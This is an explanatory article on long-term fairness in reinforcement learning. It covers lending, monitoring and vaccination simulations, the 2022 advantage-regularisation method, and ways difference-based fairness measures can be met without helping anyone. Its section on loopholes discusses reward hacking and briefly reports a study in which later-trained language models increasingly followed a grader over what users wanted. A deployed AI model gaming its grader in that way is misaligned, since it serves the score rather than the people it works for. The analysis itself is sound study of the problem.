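# Specifying Objectives in Long-Term Fairness Problems: Why Optimal Policies Need Not Be Socially Acceptable

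## Fairness over time and how it becomes an optimisation problem

Long-term fairness is a field of machine learning research that studies decision rules that change the people they are later applied to. Lenders, employers, hospitals and police forces apply such rules repeatedly to the same population, so a rule that treats two groups evenly this year may widen or narrow the gap between them over the next ten years. Researchers usually treat this as an optimisation problem. They choose a quantity to maximise, limit how far the treatment of the groups may differ, model how people respond to decisions, and have a computer search for the best rule on those terms. The people subject to the resulting rule might still reject it.

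The standard example is a bank that lends to two groups. In the version described in *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020), the announcement of a simulation toolkit from Google Research, each applicant has a credit score that affects the chance of repayment. The two groups start with different distributions of scores. The bank sets a threshold, either one for everybody or one for each group, and lends to the applicants above it. Repayment raises a borrower's score, default lowers it, and the same people may apply again. This deliberately crude model isolates a single feedback loop, in which current loans help determine who looks creditworthy later.

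### The loop as a decision process

The usual mathematical model for such a loop of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). The state is the information the bank uses to decide, here the applicant's score and group. The action is to lend or to refuse. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. At each step the bank receives a reward, a number that here represents profit. A policy is a rule that gives the decision to take in each state, or the probability of each decision. Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, treat the bank as the agent and the population of applicants as its environment, with one applicant arriving at each step.

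The bank's objective is the expected discounted reward of a policy π:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\gamma^3 R_3+\cdots\right]$$

Here $R_0$ is the reward at the first step, $R_1$ the reward at the next, and so on, when the bank follows π throughout. Each reward depends on the state and the action at its step. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in who applies and who repays. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ = 0, only the first step counts. With γ = 0.9, a profit of 100 ten steps from now counts for about 35.

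The discount factor γ can determine whether a bank approves a loan. Suppose that every loan is for 1,000 at 10 per cent interest, so that repayment earns the bank 100 and default costs it 1,000. The bank breaks even on an applicant whose chance of repaying is 10/11, or about 0.91. An applicant with a chance of 0.90 brings an expected loss of 10, so a bank that looks one step ahead refuses. Suppose instead that the bank looks two steps ahead, and that repayment would raise this applicant's chance to 0.95, making a second loan worth 45 on average, while default would end the relationship. The first loan is then worth −10 + γ × 0.9 × 45, which is positive if γ exceeds roughly 0.25, so the bank would lend to the same applicant with the same profit motive.

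### Two fairness measures on one table

The objective so far does not refer to groups. A fairness measure is a formula that scores how unequally a policy treats groups, with zero meaning equal by that formula. The two most common measures are easiest to see in a single round of loan applications. In this example, ten people apply from each group, and eight applicants in group A and four in group B would repay.

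| Lending rule | Group | Would repay | Accepted, would repay | Accepted, would default | Acceptance rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rule | A | 8 of 10 | 6 | 0 | 60% | 75% |
| Careful rule | B | 4 of 10 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 75% |
| Quota rule | A | 8 of 10 | 6 | 0 | 60% | 75% |
| Quota rule | B | 4 of 10 | 2 | 4 | 60% | 50% |

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates: P(accept | A) = P(accept | B). The quota rule meets it, and the careful rule misses it by 30 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates among people who would repay (equal true positive rates): P(accept | would repay, A) = P(accept | would repay, B). The careful rule meets this criterion exactly, and the quota rule misses it by 25 percentage points.

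Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity partly because a bank can satisfy demographic parity while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as under the quota rule. Demographic parity also rules out lending to exactly those who would repay, because the bank would then accept 80 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. Equal opportunity, however, treats repayment as a stand-in for merit. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, note that such target variables often reflect existing injustice, in which case equalising rates based on them does little good.

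Equal opportunity is also harder to check than it appears from the table, because a bank learns who repays only among the people it has accepted. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that a bank that computes the measure only on accepted applicants will always get a difference of zero, because they all received loans. The bank has to predict whether the refused applicants would have repaid, and errors in those predictions distort the measure.

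Both measures describe a single round. Suppose a repaid loan adds one point to a borrower's score and a default removes one. The careful rule then raises the average score by 0.6 points in group A and 0.3 in group B. If group A started ahead, its lead grows by 0.3 points even though the equal-opportunity difference is zero. The quota rule satisfies demographic parity but increases the lead by 0.8 points.

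A fairness requirement is the demand that such a measure stay low. It can enter the problem as a constraint or as a penalty. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses a constraint:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\Delta_t|\le\omega\ \text{ for every } t$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the groups at that step and ω is a small tolerance. A penalty instead subtracts some multiple of the difference from the reward, which puts a price on unfairness without ruling it out.

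### Finding a policy by trial

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The algorithm starts with a more or less arbitrary policy and runs it, normally in a simulator, through many rounds of lending. For each decision it estimates the advantage, which is how much more total reward follows from that decision than the current policy earns on average from the same state. It then makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and runs the updated policy again. In *Simulating Eutopia*, a study of lending to 12,000 simulated men and 12,000 simulated women, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) trained each lender for 1,000 episodes of 200 decision steps.

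This search responds only to rewards and penalties in the modelled world. The specification consists of the objective, the fairness requirement and the model of the world, and a policy is optimal if no other policy beats it under that specification. Changing any of the three can change the optimum. If refused applicants turn to a more expensive lender that the model leaves out, the search does not count their losses. In *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, Yu and colleagues (2022) gave a similar warning about their own method and added that the optimal policy need not be the most socially acceptable one.

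A learned policy need not even be optimal. Palit and colleagues gave two algorithms the same profit objective. The one that accounted for how applicants respond to the lender's policy accumulated a profit of about 7.5 million. The other, a standard method, ended up approving nearly everybody and made 1.1 million.

### From single decisions to learned policies

The two measures in the table come from work on one-off classification, which assumes that a prediction cannot influence the outcome it predicts. This assumption can fail. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a forecast that a student will drop out may prompt help that keeps the student enrolled. Jabbari and colleagues brought fairness into reinforcement learning in 2017, though without reference to demographic groups. In 2018 Liu and colleagues modelled the delayed effect of fairness rules on borrowers' scores after one round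 of lending, and in 2020 D'Amour and colleagues simulated the loop over many rounds. Researchers then developed methods for learning long-term policies with group fairness built in. Some now fit parts of the model to real records. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025), for example, estimates repayment probabilities from the data of two lending businesses, Home Credit and Lending Club. How borrowers react to a policy is still mostly assumed because, as Palit and colleagues explain, credit datasets are snapshots taken under one fixed acceptance rule, and a live experiment would mean deploying rules expected to harm people.

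The definitions have multiplied along the way. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, survey the field and set out nine formal definitions in four families:

- Effort-based definitions compare how hard it is for refused people to become acceptable. One of them, equal improvability, requires that the same share of refused applicants in each group could cross the threshold with a limited amount of effort.
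- Cumulative definitions compare totals over time. Return parity, for example, allows the expected long-run rewards of two groups to differ by no more than a set amount.
- Meritocratic definitions forbid a decision-maker to favour a less qualified candidate over a better qualified one.
- Causal definitions look at the processes that produce people's qualifications. Tier balancing requires that after a given number of rounds the hidden causes behind people's observed features be statistically independent of group.

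These definitions measure different things. A bank could give two groups the same total credit for years without narrowing the gap in their credit scores, which would satisfy some cumulative definitions but fail a causal one. Hu and colleagues use an end-state definition, in which the groups' features, such as credit scores, eventually have the same distribution. They treat fairness in each round of decisions as a separate requirement that may conflict with this goal. Gohar and colleagues find that effort-based definitions count the effort people would still have to make but ignore the effort they have already made, and that most definitions cannot handle someone who belongs to several disadvantaged groups.

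### Three questions about a policy

Asking whether a policy is good conflates three questions: whether it is optimal for its specification, whether it satisfies the fairness requirement, and whether the people affected would accept it.

If the fairness requirement is a constraint that some policy can meet, an optimal policy meets it by definition, so the first two questions have the same answer. Under a penalty, the answers may differ. For example, if closing the gap between two groups would cost the bank 500 in profit and the penalty for leaving it open is 300, the optimal policy leaves it open.

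One lender in *Simulating Eutopia* made nearly the maximum profit and met its fairness requirement, but still left a large wealth gap between men and women. Its objective was profit minus a penalty on the difference in true positive rates between the two groups. It earned 7.44 million, within one per cent of what a lender with no fairness requirement earned, and it met its requirement early. The algorithm lowers the weight on the penalty once the rates match, so from then on the lender in effect pursued profit alone. Men had started out richer, applied about four times as often and received about four times as many loans per person. The final wealth gap was 1,087 in the simulation's units, against 1,181 with no fairness requirement. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at between 5 and 7 per cent and then fell to 1.8 per cent. When Palit and colleagues penalised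 the wealth gap itself, it shrank to 46.5, but profit was about a third below the maximum.

The simulation cannot show whether borrowers would accept either lender, because it does not model their opinions. Women whose access to credit shrank over time would probably object to the first lender, but confirming this would require asking them.

Here, a policy is socially acceptable if the people affected and the wider public would endorse or tolerate it when informed about it. Toleration is a fairly low bar, since an applicant may resent a refusal and still accept the rule behind it. Popular policies are not always acceptable. A lender's policy may be well liked only because few customers know how it works, and a majority may like a policy that the minority it burdens finds intolerable. Acceptability also differs from justice, because people sometimes tolerate unjust arrangements they have grown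 used to and sometimes reject just ones.

Some researchers leave room for this judgement by computing several policies and letting people choose. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) does this because the desired balance between performance and fairness is hard to specify in advance. However, the choice can become outdated once the policy is in use. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models a lender and its applicants who agree on a policy using data gathered before deployment. The policy then changes the population the data described. In this model, the lender's results can improve while applicants become less likely to repay. This happens when the lender's loss counts classification errors, since a person who is almost certain to default is easy to classify correctly.

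## The 2022 study that stated the warning: what its method optimises and what it found

*Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, which Eric Yang Yu, Zhizhen Qin, Min Kyung Lee and Sicun Gao presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, ends with the remark that an optimal policy need not be the most socially acceptable one. Nearly all of the paper is about a training method. D'Amour and colleagues had earlier built simulations of lending and other repeated decisions and tested hand-written rules in them. Yu and colleagues trained neural networks on such simulations and looked for a way to keep group differences small with little computation. Their warning is about policies that are optimal by this method's standard, which is less clear than it first appears.

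Yu and colleagues have two objections to the obvious approach of subtracting a penalty for unfairness from the reward. First, somebody has to decide how much profit a given amount of unfairness is worth, which they call reward engineering, and that choice is hard to justify. Second, a policy trained on the combined score may exploit it, for instance by collecting only small rewards so that it never risks the penalty.

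Another existing approach, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), keeps the reward and the fairness requirement separate. At each update it looks for a nearby policy that earns more reward while keeping expected violations under a limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a documentation page for the OmniSafe software library, says CPO nearly satisfies the constraint at every update. But Yu and colleagues argue that constrained methods of this kind can take much longer to train and that, after any realistic amount of training, the policies may still violate the constraint often and perform poorly. CPO is the main learned baseline in their experiments.

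### How the method changes the learning signal

The method starts from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Like the search by trial described in the previous section, PPO makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely. It also clips each update, so that one batch of experience cannot change the policy drastically.

Yu and colleagues leave the reward alone and alter the advantage. Let $\Delta_t$ be the fairness measure at step $t$, called the disparity below, and let ω be the tolerance. PPO then learns from

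$$A^{\text{new}}_t=\beta_0A_t+\beta_1T_t+\beta_2D_t$$

Here $A_t$ is the ordinary advantage, and the weights $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive. The value-threshold term is $T_t=-\max(0,\ \Delta_t-\omega)$, which is negative whenever the disparity exceeds the tolerance. The decrease-in-violation term $D_t$ is $-\max(0,\ \Delta_{t+1}-\Delta_t)$ when the disparity exceeds the tolerance and zero otherwise, so it is negative only when the disparity is already too high and the latest step has made it worse.

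Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the disparity is 0.20, and the weights are 0.05, 0.32 and 0.63, the values used in one of the study's tasks. Consider a decision with an ordinary advantage of 1. If the disparity then rises to 0.22, the three terms are 0.05, −0.048 and −0.0126, which add up to about −0.011, so PPO makes the decision less likely. If the disparity falls or stays the same, the last term is zero and the total is 0.002, which is slightly positive.

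The design borrows the Lyapunov function from control theory. This is a quantity that is zero at a system's resting point, positive everywhere else, and falling along every path the system can take. If such a function exists, the system will settle at the resting point, as a marble does at the bottom of a bowl. Yu and colleagues use the disparity as this quantity. Checking that it always falls would require the system's equations, which a learning algorithm does not have, so they compare the disparity at successive steps of simulated runs.

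However, the guarantee does not carry over. Lyapunov's condition requires the quantity to fall everywhere, but this method only penalises a rise, and a large enough gain in reward can outweigh the penalty.

### Which terms do the work

The threshold term has a weakness that Yu and colleagues do not discuss. It depends on the disparity before the decision, so it has the same value whichever decision the policy takes. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences between decisions, and adding the same number to all of them changes nothing on average. For any quantity $b(s)$ that does not depend on the action,

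$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,b(s)=b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla 1=0$$

because the probabilities of the actions always sum to 1. Take a lender that approves an applicant with probability 0.7, and let one parameter, the log-odds of approval, control that probability. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.3 for approval and −0.7 for refusal. A threshold penalty of −0.15 on both decisions contributes 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.15) + 0.3 × (−0.7) × (−0.15), which is zero. In the earlier example, the −0.048 therefore cancels out across the available decisions, and only the −0.0126 counts against the one that widened the gap.

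This cancellation is exact when the update is unclipped and averaged over all actions. Real training uses finite batches, in which the term adds noise. Clipping also treats positive and negative advantages differently, so a penalty that flips an advantage's sign can have some effect. There is no evident reason for these side effects to push the policy towards lower disparity.

Almost the same formula does work when it is part of the reward. Rewards accumulate, so a high disparity at step 50 lowers the estimated value of the decisions at steps 40 and 45 that helped cause it. When the formula is added only to the advantage at step 50, it penalises that step's decision for a disparity that already existed. Valdrighi and colleagues, who reuse the threshold term in their own algorithm, addressed a version of this problem. When the measure compares the groups' qualifications, they base the term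 on the next step's disparity, because a decision cannot affect the current one.

The decrease term depends on the decision through the state that follows, but it covers only one step. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) raises this as one of two objections. A loan that widens the gap today and narrows it over the next ten rounds counts as harmful. The term also doesn't reward progress, since it is zero whether a decision halves the gap or leaves it unchanged. In principle, a policy could hold the disparity at 0.20 forever without the exact gradient pushing it down. In practice, a running average rarely stays constant, so discouraging increases will tend to lower it.

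The decrease term also weakens as the record grows. Suppose 100 of one group's applicants so far would have repaid, and the bank has accepted 60 of them. Accepting the next applicant who would repay raises the true positive rate to 61/101, or about 0.604, and refusing lowers it to 60/101, or about 0.594, a difference of about 0.01. After 1,000 such applicants, the difference is about 0.001. In two of their three tasks, Yu and colleagues rescale all three terms to a common range before adding them, which may offset part of this effect.

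Xu and colleagues also object that the method treats disparity as a property of the current state, when it depends on the whole history of decisions. Adding the running totals to the state could address this, but the policy in the lending task receives only the applicant's credit score and group, and the one in the vaccination task receives only who is healthy. These inputs don't show whether the disparity is currently above or below the tolerance. The control-theory analogy therefore fits poorly, since a thermostat measures the temperature it regulates.

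### Incident monitoring

Yu and colleagues compared three PPO agents on every task. The unconstrained agent learns from the reward alone, the penalty agent has a fairness penalty in its reward, and the regularised agent uses the modified advantage. They also ran CPO and one or two hand-written rules.

In the monitoring task, an agent divides six units of attention among five sites. Incidents occur at random at each site, and each unit of attention can uncover one of them. Attention also deters incidents. Each unit lowers the site's average incident rate by 0.1 for the next step, while the rate rises by 0.1 at a site that receives no attention. The reward at each step is the number of incidents found minus a quarter of the number missed. For each site, the number of incidents found so far is divided by one plus the number that have occurred there so far. The fairness measure is the largest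 difference in this ratio between any two sites.

The handwritten rule here is greedy: it estimates the incident rates and gives each unit of attention to the site where an incident is most likely. D'Amour and colleagues had found it the fairest of the rules they tried. All three PPO agents earned more reward than this rule. The greedy rule ended the run with the lowest disparity, but the penalty and regularised agents were more consistently fair during the run, and the unconstrained agent was the least fair. The reward used for evaluation in this task includes a fairness term, so a fairer agent scores higher partly by definition.

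The CPO agent drove incident rates to zero early in the run, and Yu and colleagues attribute its poor score to this. Agents are rewarded for finding incidents, so an agent that prevents them all has none left to find. The PPO agents kept the rates within a range they could control and continued to find incidents, though people living near the sites would presumably prefer the CPO agent's zero rates.

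The greedy rule worked tolerably with five sites, but when Yu and colleagues raised the number to ten, the average incident rate under the rule rose sharply. The rule tends to concentrate units on one site after another. With five sites, putting all six units on one of them lowers its rate by 0.6 and raises the other four by 0.1 each, so the total falls by 0.2. With ten sites, the same choice raises nine rates, and the total grows by 0.3 at every step. Covering six of the ten sites with one unit each would still have reduced the total by 0.2.

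The learned agents coped with the change. The regularised agent beat the penalty agent on both reward and fairness. CPO roughly matched the regularised agent on fairness and was ahead on reward early in the run, but took two to three times as long to train. Even after its collapse, the greedy rule scored fairer than the penalty and unconstrained agents. This is possible because the measure compares sites with one another and does not count how many incidents are missed overall.

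The five-site version is a weak test of fairness methods, because when Xu and colleagues reran it, even the unconstrained agent reached a disparity of only about 0.05, and every method did about equally well. They then built a harder version, with 30 units of attention and incident rates that rise much faster than they fall. They also changed the reward to count only missed incidents, which removes the agent's incentive to keep incidents occurring so that it can find them. In that version, their own method, which takes all future steps into account, achieved the lowest disparity and the highest reward.

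### Lending

The lending task resembles the bank example in the previous section. Applicants from two groups arrive one at a time with credit scores from 1 to 7, and one group starts with lower scores on average. The reward is the change in the bank's cash. The fairness requirement is equal opportunity, measured by the difference between the groups' true positive rates.

One of the two handwritten rules maximises profit. The other maximises profit subject to equal true positive rates, using the exact distribution of scores in both groups and the exact chance of repayment at each score. Yu and colleagues report that this second rule was the fairest. The regularised agent, which lacked that information, earned more than the second rule and kept disparity at what they call a competitive level. Its lead over the penalty agent was smaller than in the monitoring task.

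CPO was among the fairest lenders but failed to make a profit. Yu and colleagues observe that profit roughly tracked the number of loans each agent made, so CPO probably lent very little. That could explain its fairness, because a bank that lends to nobody has a true positive rate of zero for every group. They had expected similar overcaution from penalties in the reward, although CPO has no such penalty. Their hyperparameter tables cover only the PPO agents, so it is hard to judge whether a better-tuned CPO would have found a profitable policy.

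Apart from CPO, the agents with a fairness requirement earned more than those without one. Yu and colleagues suggest that lending more is a risk that pays off. The earnings advantage does not seem to be general. In the lending simulation of Valdrighi and colleagues, which has ten score levels and makes defaults expensive, each lender starts with 1,000 units of money. Plain PPO finished with about 1,625 and an average disparity of 0.38. The 2022 method finished with about 1,157 and a disparity of 0.05, so fairness reduced the gain by roughly three-quarters.

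That second result required data on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which no real bank has. When Valdrighi and colleagues gave the 2022 method outcomes only for accepted applicants, its disparity was 0.37, about the same as plain PPO's. The method can therefore reduce disparity substantially despite the cancelling threshold term, but only with an accurate measure of disparity, which the simulator supplied in the original study.

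### Vaccination on a social network

The last task uses a well-known friendship network from a karate club. The infection starts with the best-connected member and spreads for one step before the agent can act. Each run lasts 20 steps. At each step, a susceptible person with $n$ infected neighbours catches the disease with probability $1-(1-0.5)^n$, which is 0.5 for one neighbour and 0.75 for two. Infected people recover with a probability of only 0.005 per step, so most stay infected for the whole run. The agent can vaccinate one person per step, and the vaccine works only on someone who is still susceptible. The reward is the share of the network that is not infected.

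To measure fairness, Yu and colleagues split the network into two communities with an algorithm that removes the links lying on the most shortest paths between members. For each community, they divide the total vaccinations so far by the total new infections so far plus one, then take the difference between the two ratios. The measure therefore uses infections to represent need, so a community with more cases should receive more vaccine.

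The penalty and regularised agents quickly drove this difference towards zero. They earned about the same reward, with the penalty agent slightly ahead, so here the new regularised method did no better than the penalty approach that Yu and colleagues wanted to replace. Vaccinating susceptible people at random came next in fairness. The difference grew steadily under the unconstrained agent and under a rule that vaccinates the people with the most neighbours first. CPO was again among the fairest but earned the lowest reward.

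Xu and colleagues also found little difference in disparity between the fairness methods on this task. They then made the task harder by letting recovered people become susceptible again, with a probability of 0.2 per step. The regularised agent now ended with a relatively large disparity, while their own method reached a disparity of 0.01 and earned as much as the unconstrained agent. They see this as evidence that looking one step ahead can be insufficient. The penalty agent also reached 0.01 but earned much less.

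These results support the claim that trained policies can outperform simple handwritten rules in these simulations. They provide weaker support for the regularised advantage itself, which clearly beat an ordinary penalty in the ten-site monitoring task but had a smaller lead in lending and none in vaccination.

### How much is still chosen by hand

Yu and colleagues present their method as a way to impose fairness without reward engineering. In a narrow sense it is, because the fairness requirement no longer appears in the reward. However, the method needs a fairness measure, a tolerance and three weights, and people choose all of them. Yu and colleagues list these weights:

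| Task | Ordinary advantage (β₀) | Threshold term (β₁) | Decrease term (β₂) | Penalty agent's fairness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident monitoring | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 10 |
| Lending | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Vaccination | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The ordinary advantage has 5 per cent of the total weight in monitoring, 50 per cent in lending and 60 per cent in vaccination. These shares are not directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues rescale the terms in lending and vaccination but not in monitoring. This makes the weights harder to interpret than a penalty. A critic can ask whether one unit of disparity is worth ten incidents, but it is not obvious how to question a weight of 0.63 on a one-step change in disparity.

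The tables give no value for the tolerance. When Xu and colleagues ran the method, they used 0.005 in lending and 0.05 in the other two tasks. They also gave the two fairness terms equal weights of 0.25 in lending, 0.1 in vaccination and 0.15 in monitoring, which are quite different from the original weights. Neither set of values follows from the tasks themselves.

The rewards involve similar choices. In the monitoring task, a missed incident counts a quarter as much as a found one, and preventing an incident earns nothing. Yu and colleagues object to penalties because anyone can question the weights behind them, but that objection also applies to their own method.

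### What "optimal" means here

A penalty or a constraint determines which policy counts as optimal, but the modified advantage does not. Yu and colleagues say on their poster that they change how the algorithm optimises but not what it optimises. Taken literally, this means that the objective in lending is still profit, and the optimal policy is the most profitable one, however unfair. The added terms would then steer training away from that policy.

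Yu and colleagues probably mean the constrained problem, since they write of optimality under the definitions of both the objective and the fairness constraints. But training with fixed weights does not ensure that the final policy meets the constraint. In lending, Xu and colleagues report that their own method reached a disparity of 0.02, more than 75 per cent below the regularised agent's. The regularised agent's disparity must therefore have been above 0.08, at least sixteen times the tolerance they had set for that agent.

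The original lending results also cast doubt on whether training found the best policy even for profit alone. The unconstrained agent, trained only for profit, earned less than the penalty and regularised agents. A profit-maximising policy could not have earned less, unless discounting made it favour early profits over the final balance. Yu and colleagues write that their approach guarantees optimality under the chosen definitions, but neither the paper nor its appendix proves this. In these experiments, "optimal" is best understood as the best policy that a particular training run found.

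### The warning

The warning applies however well the training worked, because even a perfect optimiser is optimal only relative to the objective and fairness constraint it was given. Yu and colleagues accept this limit and add that the best way to minimise the constraint "does not necessarily correspond to the most socially acceptable way" to solve the problem. This part of the warning is close to a matter of logic, since the specification contains no information about what people would accept except what its designers built into it. In the monitoring task, for example, the agent that stopped incidents did badly by the reward Yu and colleagues used, though they do not present this as an illustration of the warning.

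They also warn that a fairness requirement can cause behaviour that is unexpected and, from a different perspective, unfair. This is a stronger claim, because it means the requirement may create a new problem. Hu and colleagues offer one such perspective on lending. They object that the 2022 study applies traditional fairness measures directly and ignores the distinct requirements of long-term fairness. Under their end-state definition, the two groups' credit scores would have to converge, which equal true positive rates do not ensure. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* uses the 2022 method as a baseline for lending but judges long-term fairness by the groups' qualifications.

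Yu and colleagues conclude that it is vital to formulate objectives and fairness requirements correctly, but do not say how. They do not demonstrate either part of the warning. Their experiments score each task on a single fairness measure and do not search for policies that satisfy it while failing another. Yu and colleagues also do not ask anyone whether the resulting policies are acceptable. The first author's master's thesis, *Policy Optimization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (Yu, 2024), reprints the study and repeats the warning word for word, but adds no experiment to test it.

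## How a fairness measure can be met without making anyone better off

Most group fairness measures have the form of a difference:

$$\Delta=|\mu_A-\mu_B|$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are averages for the two groups, such as their acceptance rates or true positive rates. Δ is zero whether both averages are 5 or both are 1. Lowering both by the same amount never changes Δ, so requiring it to stay small sets no minimum for how well either group must do. Yu and colleagues warned that a fairness requirement might cause behaviour that looks unfair from a different perspective, but gave no example. Such examples are easy to construct because the requirement sets no minimum.

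Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, describe a family of such requirements. A regulator assigns each borrower a utility from receiving a loan, gives refusal a utility of zero, and requires the average utility of the two groups to be equal. If every loan has a utility of 1, the requirement is demographic parity. If only loans to people who would repay have utility, and the regulator adjusts for how many such people each group contains, the requirement is equal opportunity. A bank that refuses everybody gives both groups an average of zero, so it meets every requirement in the family. Ben-Porat and colleagues mention this only as a technical convenience, since it ensures that the bank always has at least one permitted policy.

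### Loopholes in the three measures of the 2022 study

In the lending task of Yu and colleagues, the fairness measure is the difference between the groups' true positive rates. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A would repay, and 400 of 1,000 in group B. A bank that lends to 8 of the 800 and 4 of the 400 has a true positive rate of 1 per cent in both groups. The difference is zero, but 1,188 applicants who would have repaid get no loan.

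The monitoring task compares sites by the number of incidents found divided by one plus the number that occurred. Suppose nine incidents have occurred at each of two sites, and the agent has found eight in the north and two in the south. The ratios are 0.8 and 0.2. The agent could close the gap by finding the next 30 incidents in the south, which would raise the ratio there to 32/40, or 0.8. It could also close the gap by missing the next 30 in the north, which would lower the ratio there to 8/40, or 0.2.

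In the vaccination task, the measure divides the doses given in each community by one plus the number of new infections there. Suppose the agent has given 6 doses in the first community, which has had 2 new infections, and 2 doses in the second, which has had 3.

| What happens next | First community | Second community | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6/(2+1) = 2 | 2/(3+1) = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Six more doses in the second community, all for people who have recovered | 2 | 8/(3+1) = 2 | 0 |
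| Nine more infections in the first community | 6/(11+1) = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Giving six doses to recovered people would close the gap without protecting anyone, because the formula counts doses given regardless of who receives them. Nine more infections in the first community would also close the gap, but would make that community sicker.

The measures allow these solutions, but Yu and colleagues do not report that any trained agent used them. The reward also discourages most of them. A bank loses profit on every reliable borrower it refuses. In the monitoring task, finding 30 incidents adds 30 to the reward, while missing 30 subtracts 7.5. The karate club in the vaccination task has 34 members and infected people rarely recover, so nine more infections would lower the reward by about 0.26 at nearly every later step.

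The reward is a weaker safeguard against wasted doses, because they don't lower it once nobody is left to protect. The study's two handwritten vaccination rules keep vaccinating after the last susceptible person is gone, and those doses still count toward the fairness measure. A heavy penalty for unfairness also weakens this safeguard. The penalty agent in the monitoring task had a fairness weight of 10, so a gap of 0.6 lowered its reward by roughly 6 at every step. With that weight, an agent with too little attention to cover every site might gain reward by neglecting the north site.

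Researchers call the exploitation of such a loophole reward hacking. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) distinguishes it from negative side effects, which arise when designers leave out something that seemed irrelevant but mattered. Reward hacking requires no cunning, because trial-and-error search keeps whatever raises the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in language models. The researchers took versions of an OpenAI model from successive stages of training and taught them that the grader rewarded one thing while users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded.

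Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, connect the problem with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They consider difference measures useful for detecting that a system treats groups differently, but object to using them to decide which system to deploy.

### What sets the level

Parity can hold at any level, so the rest of the objective determines which level a policy reaches. Developers usually choose the most accurate model among those that treat the groups nearly equally. As Mittelstadt and colleagues explain, changing a classifier's least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least. The most accurate way to equalise two rates is therefore to change doubtful cases in both groups, raising the lower rate and lowering the higher one. Raising only the lower rate would mean changing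 predictions that are more likely to be right. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that adjusting both groups is optimal when the classifier's confidence matches how often it is right.

Profit has a similar effect. In the model of Ben-Porat and colleagues, the bank may use a different lending rule for each group. Suppose it wants to accept 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, and its losses grow with the square of the distance from those rates. Under demographic parity, it would accept 45 per cent of each group if they are the same size, and 57 per cent of each if group A is nine times as large. Group B gains and group A loses in both cases. The bank could also satisfy parity by refusing everybody, but that would cost it far more.

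This is why Ben-Porat and colleagues can prove that the requirement helps the disadvantaged group whenever the regulator correctly identifies that group. The regulator may be wrong, because it has to guess how much a loan is worth to people. Suppose 40 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B receive loans. If the regulator values every loan at 1, group A looks worse off. But if members of group A have no other source of credit, a loan may be worth 3 to them, which makes their average benefit 1.2, compared with 0.6 in group B. Equal acceptance rates of 50 per cent would then lower group B's benefit to 0.5, even though group B was already worse off.

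The reassuring result also depends on the bank's freedom to treat the groups separately. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) study a classifier that must apply one boundary to everyone. They find that a stricter fairness requirement can reduce the welfare of both groups, where a group's welfare is the share of its members whom the classifier accepts. The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which scores each person by a weighted sum of features and accepts those with positive scores. Training adjusts the weights to separate qualified from unqualified people by a wide margin with few errors.

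Constraining acceptance rates directly would make this optimisation problem hard to solve. Like others before them, Hu and Chen constrain a stand-in:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar z)\,s_i\right|\le\epsilon$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of person $i$, $z_i$ is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, $\bar z$ is the average of $z_i$, and ε is the tolerance. For groups of fixed size, the requirement limits the difference between their average scores. But average scores can converge while acceptances fall. Suppose three people in group A score 4, 1 and −2, and three in group B score 1, −1 and −3. The averages are 1 and −1, and the classifier accepts two people from group A and one from group B. If new weights give group A scores of 1, −2 and −2 and everybody in group B a score of −1, both averages are −1. This meets the requirement perfectly, but the classifier now accepts only one person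 from group A and nobody from group B. The scores are invented, and training on real data need not produce them.

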